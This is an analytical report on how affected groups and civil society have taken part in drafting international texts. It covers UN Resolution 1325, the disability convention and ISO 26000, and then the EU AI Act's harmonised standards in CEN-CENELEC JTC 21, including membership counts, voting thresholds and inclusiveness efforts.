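By August 2004 governments had taken back some of the access. NGOs could still attend the committee's plenary meetings but could no longer take part in the discussion, according to the National Council on Disability's *Update on the UN Convention on the Rights of People with Disabilities* (2004). They could join the small informal meetings. The organisers held these one at a time because small delegations could not staff two at once, and this also suited the NGOs. But the National Council on Disability warned that NGOs might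 have to negotiate their role again before the next session.

### How the caucus worked, and what became of Article 24

The International Disability Caucus listed 59 member organisations on one of its papers, including Save the Children and the World Union for Progressive Judaism as well as organisations of disabled people. By August 2006 it had a regular way of reaching a position, which it described in a covering letter to its proposals. Small online groups worked through the articles, the whole caucus looked for consensus on the results, and a team of editors adjusted the language before a final round of approval.

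The caucus presented its proposals as edits to the chair's text, with replacement wording. In its first edit, it proposed a shorter title for the treaty, whose draft title began "Comprehensive and Integral International Convention" and went on for another line. The adopted title is short. A delegate who agreed with an edit could propose it without doing any drafting, which was much like the help the 1325 coalition had offered Namibia.

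Article 24, on education, is the clearest case of wording that changed in the caucus's favour. Negotiators removed an earlier provision for a choice of segregated "special" schooling. Other passages could still have justified teaching disabled children separately, and the argument over them lasted into the final days of the last session, in August 2006. Governments then adopted new wording that included "the goal of full inclusion". CSIE, a British centre that campaigns for inclusive education and so was not a neutral observer, credits the caucus and dozens of state delegations. With so many governments on the same side, the phrase can't be attributed to the caucus alone, but disability organisations were still influencing operative text in the last fortnight.

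Disability organisations also pressed early on for protection in wars and disasters. The initial drafts had barely touched the subject, but the treaty covers it in Article 11. Article 6, on women with disabilities, was harder to secure. A participant who worked within Mali's delegation told Humanity & Inclusion that its birth was "very painful" because some countries resisted it. As with Resolution 1325, some people worked on both the NGO and government sides, and this participant described putting pressure on governments while sitting with one of them.

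### ISO's six categories

ISO 26000 is a guide to social responsibility that covers subjects including human rights, working conditions, the environment and consumer issues. ISO's usual practice of leaving the work to national delegations suited these subjects poorly. According to the Pacific Institute (2013), a Californian research organisation, Western Europe had a small fraction of the world's people but almost half the voting base in ISO's work. At meetings on environmental management, consultants, certifiers and standards officials together outnumbered industry representatives.

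For this standard, ISO created a working group of experts in six categories: industry, government, labour, consumers, NGOs, and "service, support, research and others", which in practice meant academics, consultants and standards bodies. In its guidance on the categories, ISO (2005) tried to keep experts from joining the wrong one. Only independent workers' organisations could designate labour experts, which excluded personnel managers and NGOs that campaign on working conditions. NGOs had to tell the others in their category where their money came from and roughly how much of it came from companies. Firms that sold certification services could not join the industry category.

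The rule for labour nearly guaranteed that affected people chose their own representatives. Under the rule for NGOs, an organisation needed a public-interest aim, but it could speak for people who were not its members and had not chosen it.

Each country could send up to six experts, and ISO urged national standards bodies to balance them across the categories. About forty international organisations could send up to two each. *The ISO 26000 International Guidance Standard on Social Responsibility* (Ward, 2011) describes these rules. Halina Ward represented an NGO, the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), through most of the process and warns that the account is not neutral. Most national delegations still lacked at least one category, most often labour, according to a count by industry critics of the project in *Can ISO, in its current form, be an organization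 for societal standards?* (2009).

ISO did better on the balance between developed and developing countries. The Brazilian and Swedish standards bodies ran the secretariat together, and one expert from a developed country and one from a developing country led each subcommittee. ISO (2005) reported that 21 of the 43 countries at the first meeting, in March 2005, were developing countries. Two years later, after it became clear that several hundred people could not draft in plenary, the working group created a smaller drafting task force. Each category had two seats on it, one for a developed country and one for a developing country, according to ISO (2008).

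The meetings were in English, however, and moved fast. *The ISO Working Group on Social Responsibility* (2007), by the Dutch research NGO SOMO, reports that this often kept experts from developing countries from being heard in plenary, even though they were by then the majority. SOMO still thought the process worthwhile and urged other NGOs to join.

Money was a bigger obstacle for some. The working group held eight international meetings, in cities as far apart as Bangkok, Sydney and Santiago. One of its task groups raised funds for people who could not afford to come, but most participants paid their own way, according to *Power and Institutions in Global Standardization* (Bres and Raufflet, 2011). The study drew on interviews with participants and observation of the Québec meeting. An NGO had to justify the expense to its funders without knowing whether taking part would give it any influence.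 Greenpeace considered participation a waste of resources and stayed away.

### Who wrote the comments and who cast the votes

Participants could submit written comments on each draft, and ISO published the comments. In *Stakeholders’ Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development*, Balzarova and Castka (2012) took all the comments on one early working draft, more than 2,000, and checked which had changed the next draft. This kind of check is impossible for Resolution 1325. Balzarova and Castka counted a comment as accepted if the drafters adopted it entirely or if it significantly influenced the new text.

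| Category | Experts and observers, February 2007 | Comments | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 91 | 683 | 186 (27%) |
| Government | 67 | 201 | 47 (23%) |
| Consumers | 41 | 250 | 74 (30%) |
| Labour | 25 | 89 | 25 (28%) |
| NGOs | 63 | 264 | 65 (25%) |
| Service, support, research and others | 77 | 236 | 69 (29%) |

The drafters treated the categories about equally, but industry got far more of its suggestions into the text because it made far more. It had the most people, and they wrote about seven comments each, compared with about four each for NGOs and labour. Balzarova and Castka conclude that this volume made industry the most influential group.

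That is probably right for most of the text, but the method gives a minor correction the same weight as a new principle, and more than half of the comments tried to improve the wording. Groups also had the most influence on their own subjects. For instance, the drafters took most of the consumer experts' advice on the consumer chapter, and labour was influential on labour issues.

Comment counts also leave out the help labour got from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which unions, employers and governments set labour standards. Before the first meeting, ISO had signed an agreement with the ILO that ISO 26000 would be consistent with the ILO's own standards, and labour experts cited this agreement when they wanted changes. *Interactive Strategies for Advancing Marginalized Actors in Transnational Governance Contests* (2018) explains that this worked because ISO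 needed the ILO's legitimacy, so a weak group could gain influence by bringing in the ILO. The women's coalition had used agreed language in a similar way, but no UN agency had a signed right to defend that language in the negotiations.

The experts worked by consensus, which in ISO does not require unanimity. At the last meeting, in Copenhagen in 2010, they discussed a passage on taking precautions before the science is certain. Consumer experts had earlier kept the words "cost-effective" out of their chapter's version, but they accepted the words in return for a sentence telling organisations to weigh long-term costs and benefits as well as short-term costs. The leadership kept that sentence even though the US government's expert objected to the end, whereas in the Security Council the United States could have vetoed the whole text.

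But only national standards bodies could vote on the experts' drafts, and the draft they voted on in early 2010 passed narrowly. Of the 78 participating bodies, 18 voted against, and two more votes against would have sent it back for another round. The draft listed sexual orientation among the grounds on which organisations should not discriminate. Many national delegations objected in identical words that this conflicted with religion, national law and local culture. Eight of the 18 votes against came from Iran, Libya and the Gulf states, although not all of these countries had commented on this point. In Copenhagen the experts replaced "sexual orientation" with "personal relationships". Six of the eight then voted for the standard, which passed that September with 93% of the counted votes.

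This was a loss for an affected community, because the first phrase could give a gay employee some protection, while the second could mean almost anything. The experts made the change themselves, but they made it because people outside the room could vote.

### What a seat added

Drafting from outside was much faster. The 1325 coalition needed less than eight months from its founding to the vote. The disability convention took more than four years, and ISO 26000 took five and a half from the first meeting to approval. The texts differ too much in length for a fair comparison, but a seat does commit an organisation to staying until the end. The women's coalition needed a few people in New York, some expensive books and travel for its speakers. A seat at ISO required years of reading drafts and flying to meetings, on top of work in a national committee.

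In return, people with seats could see how their wording was being changed and respond. That seems to have mattered more than the right to write the first draft. The disability organisations were full members of a drafting group for only two weeks, but they made gains on Article 24 more than two years later because they were still present at the negotiations. The 1325 coalition wrote a first draft but could not defend its wording in the negotiations.

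NGO experts at ISO did not keep everything they had won as drafters. They had secured a broad idea of an organisation's "sphere of influence", which could make a company answerable for more than its direct effects. In November 2009 John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on business and human rights, asked the working group to bring the term into line with his own narrower framework. Ward reports that the drafters accepted Ruggie's criticism, although in Ward's view Ruggie's process had arguably been less inclusive than ISO's.

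It is impossible to say which method preserved the largest share of the outsiders' text, because the 1325 draft is not public, the disability organisations worked with governments on a shared text, and the figures for ISO 26000 cover only one early draft. The formal processes left much better records, so an affected community can check what its representatives asked for and what they got.

The disability convention had the best representation of the three, because several of the NGOs in its working group were membership organisations of disabled people. It also had an advantage that is hard to copy, since blind and deaf people already had world federations in 2003. People mistreated by a company's suppliers had no equivalent to send to ISO unless they belonged to a union.

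### Whether it helped that nobody could certify ISO 26000

ISO ruled out certification for ISO 26000 before the working group first met. Companies can pay an auditor to certify that they meet ISO's quality management standard, and many customers insist on it, but for ISO 26000 the organisation asked for guidance, with "should" throughout instead of "shall". According to Ward, many in industry had feared that NGOs would use a standard on corporate responsibility against companies, and ISO's advisers had also widened the subject to the responsibility of all organisations.

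There is good evidence that leaving out certification made the process easier to accept for those who already had power. Bres and Raufflet argue that bodies such as the ILO joined because ISO seemed to offer a place for discussion rather than a rival regulator. The effect on weaker groups is less clear. Balzarova and Castka think the lack of certification attracted NGOs that would not normally have taken part. Bres and Raufflet found that such groups feared lending legitimacy to discussions that led to no action, and joined partly because ISO's certifiable standards had changed what companies did. Consumer experts repeatedly asked for certification or some other check on companies' claims, but the drafters refused each time because ISO had already settled the matter.

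The disability convention shows that governments will sometimes let outsiders help draft a binding text. But they did so before anything was final, and each state could still decide later whether to ratify. In both cases, those with votes had a way to limit the burden the outsiders' text would place on them.

Government experts from the United States, Canada, China and India worried that ISO 26000 could affect trade disputes, and in 2009 it became clear that there would be no consensus without a clause on the subject. The finished standard states that it is not an "international standard" for the purposes of the World Trade Organization, and that it is not appropriate for certification or for "regulatory or contractual use".

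The openness therefore had a drawback. IIED's *Standards for change?* credits ISO 26000 with legitimising a broader idea of companies' responsibilities, but finds that it had limited appeal to many companies and that its effects are hard to measure. Standards bodies in Portugal and Brazil soon wrote their own certifiable versions. ISO's later advice to national standards bodies included international stakeholder groups as one of several options for involving more people. A harmonised standard for the EU AI Act could not carry a disclaimer like the one in ISO 26000, because companies would rely on the standard's legal effect.

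## 2012 to 2026: who writes AI standards and who is missing

Companies will rely on the legal effect of the AI Act's harmonised standards, so who drafts them matters more than who drafted ISO 26000. The basic rules on access to the drafting come from Regulation 1025/2012, which the EU adopted long before it planned a law on AI.

The European Union (2012) wrote in the preamble to that regulation that the legal requirements behind a standard "should be precisely defined" so that the standards bodies would not misinterpret them. The AI Act is less precise. *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a discussion paper from the British Ada Lovelace Institute, gives the example of a biometric identification system, which the Commission's proposal for the Act required to have an "appropriate level of accuracy".

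### The four funded organisations

Regulation 1025/2012 gives small firms, consumers, workers and the environment a right to representation in European standard-setting. The EU funds one organisation to represent each. People in the field call them the Annex III organisations, after the annex that sets the criteria for them.

The European Commission described their work in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The funding figures are yearly averages and cover all subjects, not only AI.

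| Organisation | Speaks for | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Follows the work but seems to take little part in technical discussions |
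| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads a task group on inclusiveness and takes part in several working groups |

The best-funded of the four represents companies, some of which presumably sell AI systems. The list suited the product standards of 2012 reasonably well, since a dangerous machine or toy mostly hurts workers or consumers. But someone a program flags for benefit fraud is neither the program's consumer nor, in that role, a worker. Equinet, the children's rights group 5Rights and the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit also take part in JTC 21, but without the guaranteed place and funding that come with Annex III status.

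### How people get into the committees

ISO and IEC founded SC 42 in 2017, and CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 in June 2021. The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards in May 2023, a year before the AI Act became law, and replaced it with an amended version in 2025.

Under the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026), a person can take part in JTC 21 as a national delegate, an observer or a working-group expert. Each country sends a single delegation, normally of no more than three people, to the committee's plenary meetings. Delegates present a position that a "mirror committee" has agreed at home. The national standards body is supposed to make sure that this position takes account of everyone the work affects, but the rules do not specify how.

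Organisations such as ETUC or Equinet can send one observer, who may attend and read the documents but not vote. They may also appoint experts to the working groups that draft the standards, alongside those appointed by the national bodies. All these experts formally serve in a personal capacity, whoever pays them. Unlike the 1325 coalition, Equinet can therefore have an equality specialist propose a sentence in the same drafting meeting as an engineer from IBM.

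A working group's draft then goes to the full committee, where the chair tries to reach consensus. If that fails, a majority of the national bodies can decide. The secretary has to record sustained opposition, including from an observer organisation, but the majority may go ahead anyway.

### The voting rule

JTC 21's standards can go through either CEN's ballot or CENELEC's, which have slightly different thresholds. Under CEN's rule, a standard passes if at least 55% of the national bodies that vote are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of the voting countries. Abstentions do not count.

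CEN has members in 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Türkiye and Switzerland. For standards that the Commission has requested, it counts the votes of all members, then separately counts the votes of members from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). If the results differ, the vote of the members from the Area decides. This follows a change in EU law that took effect in July 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, 2023).

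Liechtenstein has no member in CEN, so 29 national bodies take part in the second count. If all of them vote, a standard needs sixteen votes to reach 55%. Their countries have roughly 456 million people, and the countries in favour must have about 296 million of them, or 65%. The sixteen smallest countries have about 58 million, or 13%. Germany, France and Italy together have about 46% and could block a standard that the other 26 supported. Germany and France alone, with about a third of the population, would fall just short of blocking it.

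No single country has a veto, which is one advantage over the Security Council. But outsiders who win over a dozen small and friendly national bodies will still fail if the large ones oppose them. Campaigners' time is therefore better spent on the large countries' mirror committees, where the big companies also send their people.

### The life of one standard

EN 18286 is a quality management standard for companies that provide AI systems. It sets out the procedures they should use to plan, check and correct their own work. It was the first standard supporting the AI Act to be finished, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The table shows how it moved through the standards process.

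| Stage | EN 18286 | Can an outsider put in text? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request and proposal | The Commission asked for a standard on quality management in May 2023 | Only suggestions on the subject. The Commission consults the Annex III organisations before it issues a request |
| Working draft | JTC 21's Working Group 2 wrote it | Yes, as an expert in the group or through someone who is |
| Public enquiry | October 2025 to January 2026 | Yes, as written comments to a national standards body |
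| Formal vote | Closed on 11 June 2026 | No |
| Publication | July 2026 | No |
| Citation in the Official Journal | Still to come when the standard was published | No, but the Commission can refuse to cite it |

A European professional or scientific organisation can directly propose a new standard on a subject outside the Commission's request. Anyone else can ask a national body to propose one. At least five national bodies must then commit to taking part.

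Outside text can have the most influence at the working draft stage, but drafters must first check whether an existing international standard would do. SC 42 had already written one, ISO/IEC 42001, for organisations that develop or use AI. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 described a "big push" from the United States and large technology companies to adopt it, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). The Commission found it unsuitable because "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 eventually went through the international text line by line and kept what fitted. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

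Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, and many of its sources are anonymous, but the Commission confirms the problem with ISO/IEC 42001. The Observatory also reports that a Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was then JTC 21's editor for the European one. An editor has to follow the group's decisions, but having written the text the group starts from is an obvious advantage.

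When a group does start from scratch, it usually puts out an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies respond with their internal policies, and that those who already have a policy can frame the discussion. The 1325 coalition gained much the same advantage by having a draft ready when Namibia needed one. The rules don't prevent a trade union or a disability organisation from responding too, if it has a text and somebody in the group to present it.

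At least one group has openly asked for such help. James Davenport, a mathematician at the University of Bath, convenes the JTC 21 group that is writing the standard on bias. In the slides for his talk, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, he marks a section on measures of bias "help welcomed" and invites people to ask their national body for a nomination or to email him suggestions and papers. People who email him have no right to a reply, but a convenor who is short of material on bias may well welcome a good paragraph.

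The next chance to take part is the public enquiry, which lasts twelve weeks. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone in a CEN or CENELEC country may comment, even if they don't belong to the national body. The committee has to decide how to handle each comment, and should make it as easy as possible for commenters to attend the meeting where it discusses them. The national bodies also vote on the draft at this stage. If they approve it and the committee accepts no technical changes, the committee can skip the final vote, so the enquiry may be an outsider's last chance to influence the standard.

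A guide by the software firm Lumenova AI (2025), updated since the standard came out, dates the European enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. But DIN (2026), the German standards body, did not publish its edition of the draft until 20 February, and it invited comments until 20 April. It is unclear what JTC 21 could do with a German comment that arrived three months after the European deadline.

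In the formal vote, national bodies can only accept or reject the text. They must give reasons for a negative vote, but they may not make their approval conditional on a change. CEN and CENELEC also forbid formal discussion of the document in official meetings during the vote. A campaigner who starts lobbying at that point can at best stop the standard.

Publication did not give EN 18286 any legal effect. According to Lumenova AI's updated guide, the Commission had not yet cited the standard in the Official Journal, so companies that followed it did not get the presumption of conformity. Even after the Commission cites a standard, EU governments and the European Parliament can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

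CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces a draft standard with an annex on how companies should consult "interested parties", including the people their systems affect, about fundamental rights. The annex is marked "informative", which means that a company can comply with the standard without following it. Somebody in the working group evidently thought that affected people should have a say in how companies manage AI, but it is unclear how many affected people helped write the annex.

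### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for one. The organisation therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added others whom colleagues had named in posts, and a few from conference programmes and similar pages. By January 2025 it had found 143 people:

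| Affiliation | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European firms had one person on the committee, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

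The count has several weaknesses, most of which Corporate Europe Observatory admits. It could not confirm every membership, and the Commission told it that there were more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 people it counted, companies and consultancies could have had anything from 39% to 68% of the places, depending on who the other 57 were. Consultants could also easily be more likely than civil servants to mention the committee online, since advertising this work may win them clients, but Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias in who does so.

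The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry still had the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society was much better represented than in work on other product safety laws, which is probably true, but civil society has little representation in that other work.

A year later, however, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It cited a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness had sent to members in March 2025, but gave no breakdown or response rate. The results are on an internal platform that outsiders cannot access.

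The two counts may be closer than they look. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 45% of its sample worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. That share would have been 62% if all 24 consultants in the sample had called themselves independent. Those who worked for Deloitte and Ernst & Young could hardly have done that, but self-employed consultants might well have, whoever their clients were. The membership may also have changed between the two counts, and people who care about diversity may have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Until someone publishes the breakdown, it is reasonable to believe that company employees are the largest group and civil society is a small one, but it is uncertain whether industry has a majority.

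CEN and CENELEC sent the Ombudsman their own reply, which covers transparency but not who the members are. They say they have done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, and mention a website, a LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

The evidence on national mirror committees, which decide how a country votes, is better because a few standards bodies publish their membership lists. Corporate Europe Observatory found that two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. In France, civil society had 4% of the places and industry had more than half. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry, and the committee included more branches of Philips than civil society organisations.

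Membership lists still reveal little about who does the work. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work closely and at most five wrote the standards. This can help a small organisation, because one diligent expert may have more influence than ten inactive members. But companies can more easily pay someone to put in the time. Microsoft employees, for example, regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed at home, but has usually done much to shape it.

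A large company can also have people in several national delegations at once, because it may join the national body wherever it has a branch. One expert described hearing people from seven countries make the same point in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". At JTC 21 meetings, participants give their name and country, but not necessarily their employer. The Commission says that even the internal membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert.

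The Commission has a fair point that these committees need people who build AI systems, and companies will have to use the standard. But that does not explain why so few people on the committees should know what happens to a rejected applicant.

### Why so few outsiders take part

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute asked people inside and outside JTC 21 what kept civil society away. Most of the experts mentioned the time participation takes, the opacity and complexity of the process, and the dominance of industry. The institute spoke to only a few people, partly because it could not find out who the members were. Corporate Europe Observatory later heard about much the same problems in its own interviews.

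Time seems to be the worst barrier. Natalia Giorgi, who represented ETUC, said that taking part in meetings and combining her members' feedback was a full-time job. A participant from another non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents, and then sat opposite people who had worked on standards for twenty years. A small advice centre for benefit claimants could not spare anyone for this work.

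Taking part also costs money, because national standards bodies generally charge a membership fee and experts usually pay for their own travel. Microsoft could easily afford both. The Commission thinks EU grants cover most of the Annex III organisations' costs, but it also reports that these organisations still struggle with the length and expense of the process. Organisations outside Annex III have to apply for separate grants or find the money themselves.

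Reading a draft can cost money too. DIN sold the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80 during its public enquiry. Some national bodies let people read drafts for free on their websites, but people have to know that the website and the draft exist.

CEN and CENELEC work in English, French and German, and do not promise to translate working documents between them. Comments in French or German should come with an English translation. A Greek or Estonian organisation therefore has to do everything in a foreign language. It also has to learn the vocabulary of standards, in which the choice between "shall" and "should" can matter a great deal. At an Ada Lovelace Institute workshop for civil society organisations, few participants felt confident enough to contribute much, because they did not know European standard-setting or AI well.

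Confidentiality, by contrast, harms the organisations that have already got in. Under CEN and CENELEC rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work. A code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about each other. In the full sentence, which the Commission gives, the restriction applies to information that is not in the official minutes and allows disclosure with consent. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as a flat ban on naming anyone. The difference may not matter much in practice, since one non-profit participant believed that even saying who was on the committee was forbidden.

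An organisation with a seat can hardly consult the people it represents about a clause it is not allowed to show them. The public enquiry only partly solves this, because it comes after the drafters have spent a year or more on the text. The 1325 coalition had a similar problem when it kept its draft from most women's groups, but it chose secrecy as a tactic, whereas JTC 21's members must accept it in order to join.

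Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not yet law, and that disclosing them would damage the business of CEN and CENELEC, which earn part of their income by selling documents. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the court had not taken a position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration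 but suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

### Texts that come from ISO and IEC

All these difficulties are greater at the international level, where much of the European text originates. CEN-CENELEC reported in December 2023 that 35% of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's came from IEC. JTC 21 has been more selective, but its published progress chart showed that more than a third of the standards it was developing were very similar to ISO/IEC ones.

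The Annex III organisations have a right to take part in Europe, but SC 42 does not have to admit them. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that even if SC 42 did admit them, they would need twice the resources. Many company experts sit on both committees. These experts sometimes told JTC 21 that they were about to discuss a subject in SC 42, where most civil society participants could not join the discussion.

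There are no recent figures for the composition of ISO's committees, but a 2004 study found that NGOs made up 3% of participants in ISO's work. Evidence on the composition of SC 42 is limited. In early 2025 a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired it, and company employees led many of its working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify only some of the editors of ISO/IEC texts that JTC 21 might use, and six out of seven of those worked for companies.

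An expert in both committees said that the ISO/IEC definition of "risk" could have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against their own opportunities and profit. Nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition. The objection came only when JTC 21 tried to use it under a law about fundamental rights. By then, SC 42 had built several standards on it. An outsider who waits for the European stage may have to argue against a definition that engineers have used for years.

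### NGOs and affected people

Getting more NGOs into JTC 21 would not necessarily bring in the people AI systems affect. ETUC comes closest because it is a federation of workers' unions, and software sets the shifts or measures the output of some of their members. The equality bodies in Equinet know a lot about discrimination from handling complaints, but the people who bring those complaints did not elect them. 5Rights works on behalf of children, who could hardly attend a standards meeting themselves.

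None of the organisations that the Commission names as active in JTC 21 specifically represents benefit claimants, migrants or refugees. Yet benefit claimants are among the people the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems should protect. Corporate Europe Observatory mentions that faulty algorithms in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Australia led to false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands of people.

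No one seems to have counted the affected people on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory sorted members by employer, and the task group's questionnaire covered nationality, gender and the interests members represented. Some of the engineers have probably had a job application rejected by an automated system, but that is not why they are on the committee. The organisations of disabled people that helped to draft the disability convention could speak from experience and answer to members who shared it. A well-informed NGO can describe such experience only second-hand.

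People outside Europe have even less access, because only people in the 34 member countries have the right to comment in a European enquiry. An American or Chinese company can get round this by joining a national body through its European branch, but Kenyan workers who label data for a European AI system can't use this route. A European standard may still affect them, for instance if it covers how companies collect and label data. It may also affect job applicants in countries outside Europe where a company sells the hiring program it built for the European market.

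In principle these people could go to their own national standards body. If that body takes part in the ISO committee, its vote counts as much as Germany's. The drafting of ISO 26000 showed how much participation depends on good English and money for travel. This route would also give them access to SC 42 but not JTC 21, so they could influence a European standard only if JTC 21 adopted the international text.

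### Protocols without a committee

A company can also avoid standards committees by publishing its own specification and persuading others to use it. Google did this in April 2025 with the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, and A2A lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange requests. Google announced it with the support of more than fifty other companies. The process had involved no national delegations, public enquiry or vote, so an outsider who wanted a different rule could lobby only Google and its partners.

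Most of A2A interests only programmers. But a protocol like this can also determine whether an agent has to identify the person it acts for, or what record it leaves when something goes wrong. People who have never heard of the protocol may care a great deal about those rules.

Google soon gave up sole control of A2A, transferring it in June 2025 to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts shared software projects. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google as founding members. In some ways the project is more open than JTC 21. Anyone in any country can read the specification for free, follow discussion of changes online and propose new wording, without a nomination. But the project's steering committee consisted of people from the companies, and there is no equivalent of Annex III to reserve a place for anyone else.

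A2A has no legal effect in Europe, so companies can ignore it. But if most agents come to use it, ignoring it will be expensive, and changing it will mean changing a lot of working software. A specification like this can also become a formal standard later, after it is already finished. SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, began as a Linux Foundation project and became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021.

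## 2023 to December 2026: attempts to bring civil society into AI standard-setting

In March 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute published three proposals for getting more civil society organisations into JTC 21. The Commission had not yet formally asked for AI standards, and the AI Act was more than a year from becoming law, so there was still time to change who would write the standards. Over the next few years the EU, charitable funders and some of the committee's members tried measures similar to two of the proposals.

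### Three proposals

The most ambitious proposal was to add to the Annex III organisations, the four bodies that the EU funds to take part in standard-setting. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested new categories to match the rights and policy areas in the AI Act, such as privacy, fair elections and education. It pointed out that the existing list gave environmental groups a better claim than students to be heard on AI for schools. The Commission can adjust the criteria for an existing category by itself, but adding a category requires amending Regulation 1025/2012, which needs the European Parliament's approval.

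The second proposal was to give more grants to individuals. StandICT, an EU-funded scheme, already paid European experts to work on standards, and the institute wanted more of the money to go to people from civil society, including members of national delegations. The third was a permanent support hub. ETUC and ANEC, the Annex III organisations for workers and consumers, were already helping specialists to contribute, and a hub would make that help more secure.

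Most of the standards experts the institute interviewed wanted such people to take part. David Filip, who convened an ISO working group on trustworthy AI, thought a wider group took longer to agree but was worth the time, because people who have been left out are more likely to object later. Adam Leon Smith, who represented the British standards body in JTC 21, would have liked an expert on homelessness to help with a standard on banking, but saw less use for an expert on voting rights.

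But the experts did not want help deciding what the law's vaguer terms mean. Ansgar Koene, another British representative, said the working groups "dance around" phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to define them. Instead, they write procedures that set out the steps a company must take and the records it must keep.

James Davenport, who later asked for outside help with the standard on bias, gave the example of a program that shortlists job applicants. No British or EU law states whether the shortlist should have equal numbers of men and women, match the proportions among the applicants or follow some other pattern. Davenport thought it unreasonable to expect a standards committee to answer a question that lawmakers had avoided. ETUC's expert, Philippe Saint-Aubin, also did not want standards to replace law, partly because a uniform rule could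 leave workers in some countries worse off.

Newcomers could therefore be welcome to explain how shortlisting programs harm people but have little chance of getting a limit on that harm into the text. So the institute also suggested two ways to bypass the committee. The Commission could write its own "common specifications" where standards fell short, and a new benchmarking institute could take up the questions that JTC 21 avoided.

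### What the Commission asked for

The Commission's request for AI standards requires CEN and CENELEC to report on their progress every six months. Each report must describe how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation" of interested groups, including small firms and what the EU calls societal stakeholders. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the request also requires adequate expertise in fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* explains that the AI Act repeats the duty to involve the relevant groups.

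A duty to describe is much weaker than the arrangements for the disability convention, which reserved twelve seats for NGOs. The European Commission also seems to have learned little from it about who took part. When the Ombudsman asked how many members of JTC 21 represented industry, civil society and other groups, the Commission replied in February 2026 that it held no official statistics, and it could cite only the committee's own questionnaire.

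The Commission watched the content more closely. Seven of its officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The officials used a checklist that CEN-CENELEC and the Commission had agreed for such reviews. It requires, for example, that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests be reproducible.

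Those demands are sensible, but they make some of the things affected people might ask for harder to write into a standard. A requirement to measure the error rate separately for men and women can meet them easily, but a requirement to listen to the people a system affects can meet them only if somebody works out what a company must do and how an auditor would check it.

### The Task Group Inclusiveness

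Small Business Standards and ETUC had begun working on the problem before the Ada Lovelace Institute published its proposals. JTC 21 created a Task Group Inclusiveness at their suggestion in January 2023. ETUC has chaired it from the start, and ANEC later supplied a co-chair. A few industry representatives, some civil society organisations and the Commission take part in its monthly meetings. The group began inside the working group on quality and risk management but later moved to the committee's strategic advisory group because inclusiveness concerned every standard.

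Its best-known product is a newsletter. The first issue came out on 16 January 2024, according to CEN-CENELEC, and ETUC published the twelfth in December 2025. Subscriptions grew from just over 100 in 2024 to about 500 by early 2026, which is still a small readership for rules that will apply across the EU. Outsiders can use the newsletter to find out which group is writing what, how far it has got and when a comment period closes.

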